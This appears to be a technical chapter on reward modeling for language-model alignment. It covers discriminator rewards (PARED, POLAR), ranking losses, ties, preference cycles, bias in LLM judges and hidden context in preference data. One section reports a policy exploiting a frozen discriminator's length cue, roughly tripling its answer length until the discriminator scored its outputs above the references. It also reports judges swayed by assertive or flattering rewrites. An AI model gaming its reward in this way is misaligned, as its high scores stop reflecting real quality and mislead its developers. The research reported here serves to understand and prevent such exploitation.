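A discriminator learns to separate a policy's outputs from reference examples, but a reward model usually has to choose between several outputs from the same policy. A discriminator can do the first task well and still be bad at the second. Suppose every reference answer about bread ends with a baking tip and none of the policy's candidates does. A discriminator that detects only the tip will separate the two sources perfectly, but it will give every candidate the same score, so best-of-n will amount to picking one at random.

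*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) measured both abilities with the same discriminator. Its method, PARED, reduces each output to eight features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the length in tokens, and the proportions of five topics that an algorithm finds in the text. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, supplies the two scores, so PARED relies on an LLM judge as well as on references. The discriminator is a logistic regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products. It has only 44 weights, so a developer can read each one.

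GPT-5.1 wrote the reference answers for either an adult or a child, and GPT-OSS-20B generated the candidates. Each audience had its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children on held-out data. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen reference scores higher than a randomly chosen candidate, so chance is 0.5.

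They then used the discriminators for best-of-16 sampling and had an LLM judge compare each winner with a random other candidate for the same prompt. The judge preferred the winner in only 58.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. The figure was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult figure is within the margin of error of 50%.

Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. This is plausible, but the training data also doesn't distinguish between candidates. All are labelled "generated", so the discriminator never learns directly that one is better than another. Its preference between two candidates depends on how closely each resembles the references on the eight features. A feature that differs greatly between references and candidates, but hardly at all among the candidates, can raise the AUC without improving the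 ranking.

Training with the pairwise loss instead of a classification loss does not solve this. A developer could treat each reference as the winner over one of the policy's candidates and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. But Wiliński and colleagues note that a flexible enough model would then rank outputs by log p_ref(y) − log π(y), which gives the same order as the optimal discriminator.

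When a task has definite answers, the gap between telling reference answers from generated ones and ranking generated ones can be small. Cai and colleagues used their trained critic to run a knockout tournament between 16 of the policy's answers to each DeepMath problem. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The critic had learned only to tell expert answers from the policy's, but in mathematics a wrong answer is a strong sign that the policy wrote it.

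PARED was more useful for training than for selection. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the original model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 4,000 references available. Direct reward is a baseline that trains on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after fine-tuning |
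|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, references preferred to candidates | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

On its own, PARED did worse than supervised fine-tuning and no better than the direct reward. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, it raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, so the references contained information that fine-tuning had not captured. Its lead over DPO is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap and do not account for variation between training runs.

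The benefit of learning feature weights also depended on the policy. With Gemma 3 4B, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but the direct reward, which uses the LLM judge's scores without a discriminator, raised it to 75.9%.

### Source cues and the effect of co-training

The main objection to discriminators is that they may learn to recognize an output's source from superficial cues, such as length, formatting or word choice, which are often easier to learn than quality. If people wrote the references and a language model generated the candidates, even a difference in punctuation can be enough to tell them apart.

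Bou and colleagues reply that co-training, in which the discriminator and the policy keep learning together, removes such cues one after another. If the references are shorter than the candidates, the discriminator will at first reward short outputs. The policy then learns to write shorter ones, so length no longer separates candidates from references, and the discriminator has to rely on some other difference. With a capable discriminator and enough training, the remaining differences should increasingly concern the content.

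PARED provides the clearest test of this reply, because Wiliński and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with one they kept refitting and held everything else the same. Both runs started from the fine-tuned Qwen policy. The frozen discriminator had positive weights on length, so the policy learned to write longer answers. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the references averaged 532. For the adult audience, the length terms alone would multiply the odds that an answer of average length was a reference by about ten. By the end, the discriminator's AUC was 0.076, which means it ranked the policy's outputs above the references more than nine times out of ten.

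An optimal discriminator would not make this mistake, because it would score outputs far longer than the references close to zero. The fitted one failed because of distribution shift. Its weights were fitted before the policy wrote such long answers. When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminator on recent outputs, answers stayed at about 648 tokens and the AUC at about 0.54. The win rate over the original model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% when the discriminator was frozen.

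In a repeat of the experiment without the length feature, the frozen discriminator achieved 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%, so removing the known cue was almost as effective as continual refitting. But this works only if the developer can identify the cue in advance, which is much easier with eight named features than with raw text.

Co-training was less successful in Damani and colleagues' experiment on stories. They retrained their discriminator continually, but it relied heavily on length when it read the full text. The policy's stories alternately grew longer and shorter instead of settling at the length of the references, evidently because the discriminator switched between favoring longer and shorter ones each time it adapted. The judge's preferences also improved less. Training became steadier when another language model first condensed each story into a short description of its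 plot, style and tone, and the discriminator read only that description.

A replay buffer can counter such cycles by storing old candidates and continuing to train the discriminator on them, so that it can still detect them. Removing the buffer from RARO reduced accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4% for the smallest policy, the largest loss from removing any one part of the method. In the grant experiment, which also used a buffer, the discriminator's accuracy on new candidates repeatedly fell and recovered while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. This fits Bou and colleagues' account, in which the policy finds a new way to pass as a reference and the discriminator then learns to detect it.

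Bou and colleagues' evidence that the later differences are deeper is mostly qualitative. They read a sample of the grant abstracts and found that later ones connected hypotheses, aims and experiments more coherently. The multiplication results are stronger evidence, because a bare number leaves little room for style. But on Countdown-Code, where many expressions can be correct, the discriminator could still distinguish the sources at the end of training. They think it may have been detecting differences between valid solutions, which would be a source cue that co-training had not removed.

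The reply also applies more to training a policy than to building a ranker. Co-training removes a cue by changing the policy until its outputs no longer contain it. The discriminator does not learn to ignore the cue, so the cue can affect scores again if a developer applies the discriminator to another policy. By the end of a successful run, the discriminator has also learned to detect the small differences that remain, and it may provide little information about larger ones. Bou and colleagues note that a developer can discard the discriminator after training.

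A developer who wants to keep the discriminator as a ranker can choose the positive examples more carefully. According to Wiliński and colleagues, a 2024 method called Inverse-RLignment trained a discriminator to separate a policy's outputs after fine-tuning from its outputs before, and used the result for best-of-n sampling. Both sets of outputs come from closely related models, so the discriminator should have fewer differences of origin to exploit. However, the positive examples are only as good as the fine-tuned policy.

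### Learning from source first and rankings second

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that first trains a reward model to tell apart outputs from different sources, then trains it on preferences. The model reads a prompt, a reference output and a second output, and returns a single score for how well the second output matches the reference.

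The first stage uses no human judgments. Dou and colleagues collected outputs from a large and varied pool of language models. For each prompt they took two outputs, A₁ and A₂, from one model and a third, B₁, from another. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁)),

where r(A₁, A₂) is the score of A₂ with A₁ as the reference. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "comes from the same policy" in place of "is preferred". It teaches the reward model to recognize whether two outputs have the same source, without treating any source as better than another. A developer who later supplies references of a particular kind can then obtain scores for how closely a policy's outputs resemble them.

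At this point, source cues are exactly what the model has learned. The second stage trains it on rankings. A single policy writes three outputs to each prompt, and people rank them A, B, C from best to worst. The best output becomes the reference, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A, B) − r(A, C)).

All three outputs come from the same policy, so the reward model cannot use their origin to score B above C. It has to use whatever differences the people ranking the outputs noticed. This directly trains the ability that PARED's discriminators lacked, but it requires collecting human rankings.

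Dou and colleagues tested their POLAR reward models on questions with several ranked outputs. The top-ranked output served as the reference, and the reward model had to prefer the second-ranked output to the third. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%.

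In this test, Dou and colleagues ran each existing reward model twice, once normally and once with the reference in the prompt, and reported the better result. These models had learned to score outputs without a reference, so they had no training in using the one in the prompt. The comparison supports the POLAR system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning to tell policies apart.

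Their ablations suggest that this first stage contributed little to the accuracy gain, because models trained only on the ranked outputs remained competitive on the preference test. The first stage mattered more when Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train policies. The table gives the average score of one policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, on 20 benchmarks after training with different versions of the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

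| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.5 |
| Rankings only, no reference | 59.7 |
| Rankings and reference | 60.8 |
| Rankings, reference and first stage (POLAR) | 63.2 |

Adding a reference raised the average by about 1 point, and adding the first stage raised it by a further 2.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the policy at 56.4, so the references were useful only with the reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, POLAR raised the average from 47.4 to 56.3, while the strongest competing reward model, ten times as large, raised it to 49.6. The competing models were given the references in the preference test but not in these training runs, so this gap also overstates the benefit of the first stage.

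POLAR still needs a reference to score an output, so it cannot rank answers to a new question if nobody has written a good answer to it.

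## Learning from comparisons between candidates

Ranking K candidates yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a rater who ranks four answers provides six comparisons, and one who ranks nine provides 36. The rater reads each candidate once, which is much faster than reading two texts for every comparison.

### Rankings in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected comparisons this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters. For each prompt, a rater saw 4 to 9 outputs, scored each from 1 to 7, answered questions about it (such as whether it followed the instruction), and then ranked the set. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. Most outputs came from supervised policies, and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

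Ranking nine candidates produces 36 pairs, but these carry less information than 36 separate comparisons would. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so that pair adds nothing. Nine candidates have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no labels can hold.

Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each of nine candidates belongs to eight pairs, so the network could train on the same text in eight separate steps. Ouyang and colleagues instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same step. The network scores each candidate once, and the loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss over the prompt's pairs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly, and scoring each candidate only once reduced the computation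 needed for training. Averaging also keeps prompts with more candidates from getting more weight. With a plain sum, a prompt with nine candidates would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The average over pairs treats each pair in a ranking as a separate judgment. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of the ranking as a whole, and Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, note that researchers have used it in RLHF too. It assumes that the rater picks the best candidate first, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a candidate is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all candidates still in the list. For three candidates,

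P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)] × exp(r_B) / [exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)].

For example, if the clear, rambling and wrong answers about bread have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the exponentials of those scores are 3.32, 1.49 and 0.74. The clear answer comes first with probability 3.32 / 5.55 = 0.60, and the rambling one then beats the wrong one with probability 1.49 / 2.23 = 0.67. The probability of this order is the product of these, 0.40, so the loss is −log 0.40 = 0.92. The reverse order has a probability of 0.04.

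With only two candidates, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With three, the two approaches differ slightly. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.69 × 0.82 × 0.67 = 0.38 for the same order, but the products for all six possible orders add up to only 0.83. The other 0.17 is the probability of cycles, which a ranking cannot contain.

Plackett-Luce also assumes that a third candidate does not change how the first two compare. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with two Llama 3 models as judges. Each judge ranked outputs A, B and C, then ranked A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter judge and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When the replaced output came first in the list instead of last, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. An LLM judge's ranking of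 two candidates therefore depends somewhat on which other candidates are in the list and where they appear.

### Offsets between prompts

Like Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The training data only compares candidates for the same prompt, so it cannot correct an offset between the scores of different prompts.

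Offsets are harmless when a developer only compares candidates for the same prompt, as in best-of-n sampling and reranking. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the offset. The ideal policy under a KL penalty does not depend on the offset either, because it cancels when the probabilities for each prompt are scaled to add up to 1.

Problems arise when developers compare scores across prompts. A developer might show only answers that score above zero, or build a fine-tuning set from the top tenth of all outputs across a dataset. The second rule may select prompts with high offsets rather than good answers. Offsets also make PPO harder, because its second network must learn them to predict a typical score for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues initialized that network from the reward model, which already contains the offsets.

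They also shifted the scores so that the raters' own reference answers averaged zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with Reddit summaries. This shifts every score by the same constant, so the offsets between prompts remain. A developer could remove them by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Suppose the clear bread answer scores 1.2 and its reference 0.7, while an answer about taxes scores 3.0 and its reference 3.4. The tax answer has the higher raw score, but it is 0.4 below its reference, while the bread answer is 0.5 above its reference. If there is no reference, the developer can instead subtract the average score of several candidates from a fixed policy. The difference then measures how a candidate compares with that policy's usual output.

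### Strength of preference

The gap between two scores measures how consistently raters choose one output over the other, not how much better that output is. If 90% of raters prefer one output, the gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Two answers that differ only by an obvious typo might produce that gap, while a brilliant but controversial answer might outscore a mediocre one by much less.

If every label favors A, the best gap is infinite, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. This happens all the time in practice, since most pairs have only one label. Wang and colleagues limited the effect in GRAM with label smoothing, which treats each recorded winner as correct with a probability of only 1 − ε. If z is the winner's lead, the loss becomes

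loss = −log σ(z) + ε × z,

which is lowest at z = log((1 − ε)/ε). They set ε to 0.1, so the target for each label is a lead of 2.2, and they found smoothing critical to the model's results. (In GRAM, z is the difference between the model's internal values for the answers "A" and "B".)

Raters can also report how much better the preferred output is. A developer can then subtract a margin from the score difference in the loss, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the preferred output scores 0.8 higher, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and −log σ(0.8 − 1) = 0.80 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart.

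### Ties

In some pairs, neither output is better. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to record ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped those pairs before training. Other projects give raters only two options, so a rater who sees no difference has to guess.

Liu and colleagues worked out what guessing does to the scores. They assume that raters follow a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper. If A leads B by a true gap Δ, then

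P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − log θ) and P(B preferred) = σ(−Δ − log θ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values mean more ties. With Δ = 0.8 and θ = 2, raters prefer A 53% of the time, prefer B 18% of the time and call a tie 29% of the time. If they settle each tie at random, they record A as the winner in 67% of comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to this pair learns a gap of

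Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ))] = 0.72.

The second term always moves the gap toward zero, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). Under the same assumptions, dropping ties widens the gap because it removes the evidence that the outputs are close.

| Treatment of ties | Learned gap, θ = 2 (29% ties) | Learned gap, θ = 5 (61% ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Modeled as ties | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Turned into random wins | 0.72 | 0.46 |
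| Dropped | 1.05 | 1.32 |

None of these treatments reverses the order of a pair, so they do little harm to best-of-n if there is plenty of data. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it trades the size of each gap against the KL penalty. A smaller β would compensate if forced choices shrank all gaps by the same proportion, but at θ = 5 they shrink a true gap of 0.8 by 43% and a true gap of 5 by only 19%.

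There is limited evidence that modeling ties matters in practice. Liu and colleagues had no human data with recorded ties, so they asked two language models to find tied pairs in a dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons. One model found 847 and the other 3,553. They said so few ties would barely affect training on the full dataset, so they trained policies with DPO on smaller sets with a higher share of ties. The advantage of modeling ties grew with that share and was clear when every pair was a tie. Human raters may call ties far more often than these two models did, which would make modeling ties more important.

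### When no scores fit the comparisons

Forced choices also violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, a problem that Liu and colleagues leave out of their derivation. At θ = 5, suppose A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8. The formula shrinks each gap to 0.46, which implies a gap of 0.92 between A and C, but it shrinks their true gap of 1.6 to 0.99. No set of three scores can match all three comparisons exactly, even though the raters have consistent preferences.

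According to Pukdee and colleagues, the assumption holds exactly if the preferred and rejected outputs for a prompt are drawn independently, one from a distribution of winners and the other from a distribution of losers. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Suppose output A makes up 2% of winners and 1% of losers, and output B makes up 1% of winners and 4% of losers. Their scores are log 2 = 0.69 and log 0.25 = −1.39, so the model predicts that A beats B with probability σ(2.08) = 0.89. This matches the data, in which A beats B eight times as often as B beats A (0.02 × 0.04 against 0.01 × 0.01). In pairs made by editing, the two outputs are not independent, because each winner appears only with its own original.

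When the assumption fails, training settles for the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the Bradley-Terry loss is

the average over compared pairs of KL(raters' preference ‖ model's preference),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If scores exist that match every pair, these frequencies don't affect the ideal solution. If none exist, the frequencies decide which pairs the scores match well and which they sacrifice.

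In an extreme example, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The table shows the best-fitting order for four ways of allocating the labeling budget.

| A–B comparisons | B–C comparisons | C–A comparisons | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | All equal |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | A, B, C |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | B, C, A |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | C, A, B |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row, but any of the three outputs can rank first. In the second row, the scores are 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so the model predicts that raters prefer A to C 72% of the time, when they prefer C to A 70% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, the model ranks the outputs by their average win rate, known as the Borda count.

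Pukdee and colleagues checked this result in their synthetic 16-item problem. They altered the preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about as close to the expected ones as with the original preferences, but the predicted preference probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the original preferences.

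More data of the same kind therefore cannot remove this error. For the same reason, a rule for choosing pairs, such as comparing the best candidate with the worst, can change which ranking the reward model learns as well as how quickly it learns. If a developer changes the rule between rounds of data collection, the ranking may change even if the raters' preferences have not.

### Order effects and cycles in side-by-side judging

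An LLM judge can score each output separately, and the developer can then turn the scores into comparisons. The judge can also read two outputs side by side and pick the better one, as GRAM does.

Position bias, which GRAM offsets by averaging over both orders, can be strong. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because of it.

Suppose a judge's true lead for A is 0.8 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and whichever candidate comes first gets a bonus of 3. The judge picks A with probability σ(3.8) = 0.98 when A comes first and σ(−2.2) = 0.10 when it comes second. The average is 0.54, so A still wins, but by much less than the 0.69 that an unbiased judge would give. Judging in both orders takes twice as many judgments and keeps the bias from favoring either candidate, but a strong bias still pulls the average close to 0.5.

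Side-by-side judgments can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Tripathi and colleagues looked for cycles in UltraFeedback, varying the order of the outputs to reduce position effects. They found them in 7.6% of samples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and in 10.8% with the 8-billion-parameter one. When a developer uses a knockout tournament to pick the best candidate from a cycle, the winner depends on which candidates meet first.

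### Irrelevant features in side-by-side judging

Tripathi and colleagues mainly studied whether judging outputs side by side gives more weight to irrelevant features than scoring them separately. They built 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules that software could check, and told the judges to consider only the rules. Then they took outputs that followed all three rules and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, so the original and rewritten versions should tie. When four Llama and Qwen judges scored the versions separately, they gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the versions side by side, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases and tended to pick the rewritten one.

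The judges could usually tell when an output broke the rules. But making the rule-breaking output more assertive sharply reduced their accuracy in side-by-side comparisons if that output had broken only one or two of the three rules. Their accuracy hardly changed when they marked each output separately.

A second experiment used chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. The team recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its content, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers side by side and 9% when they scored each answer separately.

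The 35% is not an error rate, because MT-Bench answers have no checkable criterion and a clearer or more confident rewrite may really be better. The flip rate was also almost the same for all three styles (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), so any polished rewrite by a strong model might have had a similar effect. The test also favors separate marks, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip but would be useless for ranking.

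*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured both sides of this trade-off by comparing judges' choices with human preferences. The adversarial pairs came from LLMBar, where one output follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench and the chat part of RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, side by side | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, side by side | RewardBench chat, separate | RewardBench chat, side by side |
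|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Separate marks were better on the adversarial pairs, and side-by-side judging was better on all the ordinary ones. Part of the difference on MT-Bench arises because the marks are whole numbers, which often tie. On RewardBench, Jeong and colleagues used finer marks, averaging the possible numbers weighted by the judge's probability for each, and side-by-side judging still led by 4 to 12 points. Seeing both outputs evidently helps a judge detect real differences as well as irrelevant ones.

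On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o, the strongest judge, lost only 2 points when it judged the outputs side by side, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 16. All the judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

A judge can identify an output's flaws and still wrongly choose it. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its choices, then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the output it chose.

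Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each output separately, then read both analyses and choose. One prompt asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. An ordinary side-by-side judge preferred a long list of applications to a single example about a robot vacuum cleaner because the list was broader. With PREPAIR, the judge noted that the prompt had asked for one example and chose the vacuum cleaner.

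PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. When the judge wrote the same two analyses while seeing both outputs, accuracy was 37.6%, so the benefit came from reading each output alone. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini each lost about 3 points with PREPAIR, and the other two judges changed little. PREPAIR requires an extra run of the judge for each output, but a developer can reuse the analysis in every comparison that involves that output. InstructGPT's raters similarly assessed each output before ranking the set.

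Neither team trained a reward model on the two kinds of labels, so it is unclear how much the distraction affects the learned scores, though it probably has some effect. If a side-by-side judge picks the more assertive of two otherwise equal candidates, Bradley-Terry training raises the reward model's scores for assertive text, even though the model reads only one output at a time.

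## How missing context distorts a learned preference

Either the reward model or the rater can lack context for a comparison. A rater may prefer an output because of something the reward model never receives, such as the rater's income. The fitted scores can then mislead even if every label is a sound judgment. The rater may instead lack something needed to judge the output well, such as the error messages from a program that the policy ran. The labels are then wrong, and a reward model that fits them perfectly reproduces the raters' mistakes.

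### Hidden context and where it comes from

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the name hidden context to any information that affects raters' choices but is not in the reward model's input. They write u(A, z) for the utility of output A, meaning how much it is worth, in context z. In each context the output with the higher utility wins. The reward model's input does not include z, so training can only fit the overall win rate:

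P(A preferred to B) = the share of contexts in which u(A, z) > u(B, z), with ties counted as half.

Hidden context has several sources. Developers usually pool labels from many raters, whose tastes differ, and leave the raters' identities out of the input. They may also pool labels that raters gave under different instructions. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Raters may also know something that the model's input omits, such as the date. Even random misjudgments fit the definition, because their causes are also missing from the input.

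A model may be unable to use context even when the prompt contains it. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a model too limited to distinguish three queries, so it has to learn one ranking for all three.

### A majority with little to lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else.

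Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, because it wastes their time. The other 20% gain 10 units, because the grant may decide whether they can afford college. The 80% is from the paper, and the utilities are invented for illustration. Mentioning the grant has a mean utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so it is better on average than leaving it out.

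In comparisons, however, the answer without the grant wins 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore needs a gap with σ(gap) = 0.8, which gives

gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

in favor of leaving the information out. The gap would still be 1.39 if low-income students gained 1,000 units, because each of them can only report a preference, not its size.

Training a policy on these scores can make the effect much larger. If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of mentioning the grant by exp(−1.39 / β). With β = 1, the odds fall to a quarter of their starting value. With β = 0.1, they fall to about a millionth, and the chatbot almost never mentions the grant to anyone.

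### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking by Borda count, or average win rate, described in the previous section still holds for more than two outputs when hidden context affects the labels. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind the theorem to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's.

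The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each output's score is zero. For output A, this means that

average over opponents B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average over opponents B of P(A preferred to B).

The right side is A's Borda count. The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and it rises with r(A). An output with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

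The resulting order can differ from the mean-utility order even when most raters agree with the mean-utility order on every pair. The table takes its example from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues and treats the rater's identity as the hidden context. The 10% of raters who give B a utility of 1 are among the 40% who give A a utility of 0.

| Output | Utility to raters | Mean utility | Average win rate | Fitted score |
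|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

A has by far the highest mean utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B. But B ranks first because it beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater who loves an output and a rater who slightly prefers it to everything else both rank it first, so they contribute equally to its Borda count. Strong feelings therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

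Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favors compromise outputs that few people object to, and its classic critics complain that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that it can smooth away rare but important preferences.

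The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. An output's score depends on its results against every opponent, so a rater who wants A to rank above B can help by voting for C over B, even if the rater thinks B is better than C.

### How far the theorem applies to real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. They checked the result in a synthetic problem with outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upward, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so mean utility still equals the number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8 and gives the output with a mean utility of 1 the same rank as the one with a mean of 0.45.

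The requirement that pairs be uniformly random can be relaxed. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any distribution of candidates, provided that the two outputs in a pair are drawn independently from it. Each output's Borda count is then its win rate against a random draw from the same distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the scores implied by DPO put outputs in the same order.

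The ranking therefore depends on the pool of candidates as well as on the raters. In the three-output example, if A and B are equally common, B ranks first when C makes up more than a quarter of the pool, and A ranks first when C makes up less. A policy that produces many rewordings of C can change the order of A and B even if the raters' preferences stay the same. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, because samples for one prompt often repeat the same answer in slightly different words.

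InstructGPT's data came fairly close to the independence condition, since raters ranked whole sets of sampled outputs and every pair in a set went into training. Many other datasets don't come close, because developers may pair the best candidate with the worst, a model's output with a reference, or an output with an edited version of it. The fitted rewards then depend on how often each pair appears, as the cyclic example in the previous section showed, and their order may not follow the Borda count.

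Real comparisons are also scarce. Most pairs have one label from one rater, and a candidate may be compared with only one other. The network has to estimate the remaining win rates from similar prompts and outputs, and its errors can outweigh the difference between two Borda counts. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the exact scores of a particular pair of answers. The grant example is more robust because it involves only two kinds of answer. If the same 80% majority appears across thousands of similar prompts, a reward model that can't identify low-income users will learn to score the grant information lower.

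The ranking also depends on how developers process the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority. Outputs then rank by how many other outputs they beat by majority, a method called the Copeland rule. This puts A first in the three-output example, but it makes the result worse in the grant example. Every label now favors leaving the grant out, so the 20% of users who disagree have no effect.

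### When comparisons can recover the average

Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by mean utility if the deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every output, and if the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. The errors of a tired rater who is equally likely to overrate or underrate any answer satisfy this. The grant example does not, because opinions vary widely about answers that mention the grant and hardly at all about answers that don't.

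No algorithm can recover mean utility from comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data. Two outputs are enough to prove this. Output A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, output B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. In a second population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for a mean of −1. Half the raters prefer B in both populations, so the comparison data is identical, and any ranking learned from it will be wrong for at least one population.

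Numerical scores would distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting the utilities directly by least squares converges to their mean. But this requires raters to report their utilities on a common scale, and inconsistent scoring is one of the main reasons developers collect comparisons instead.

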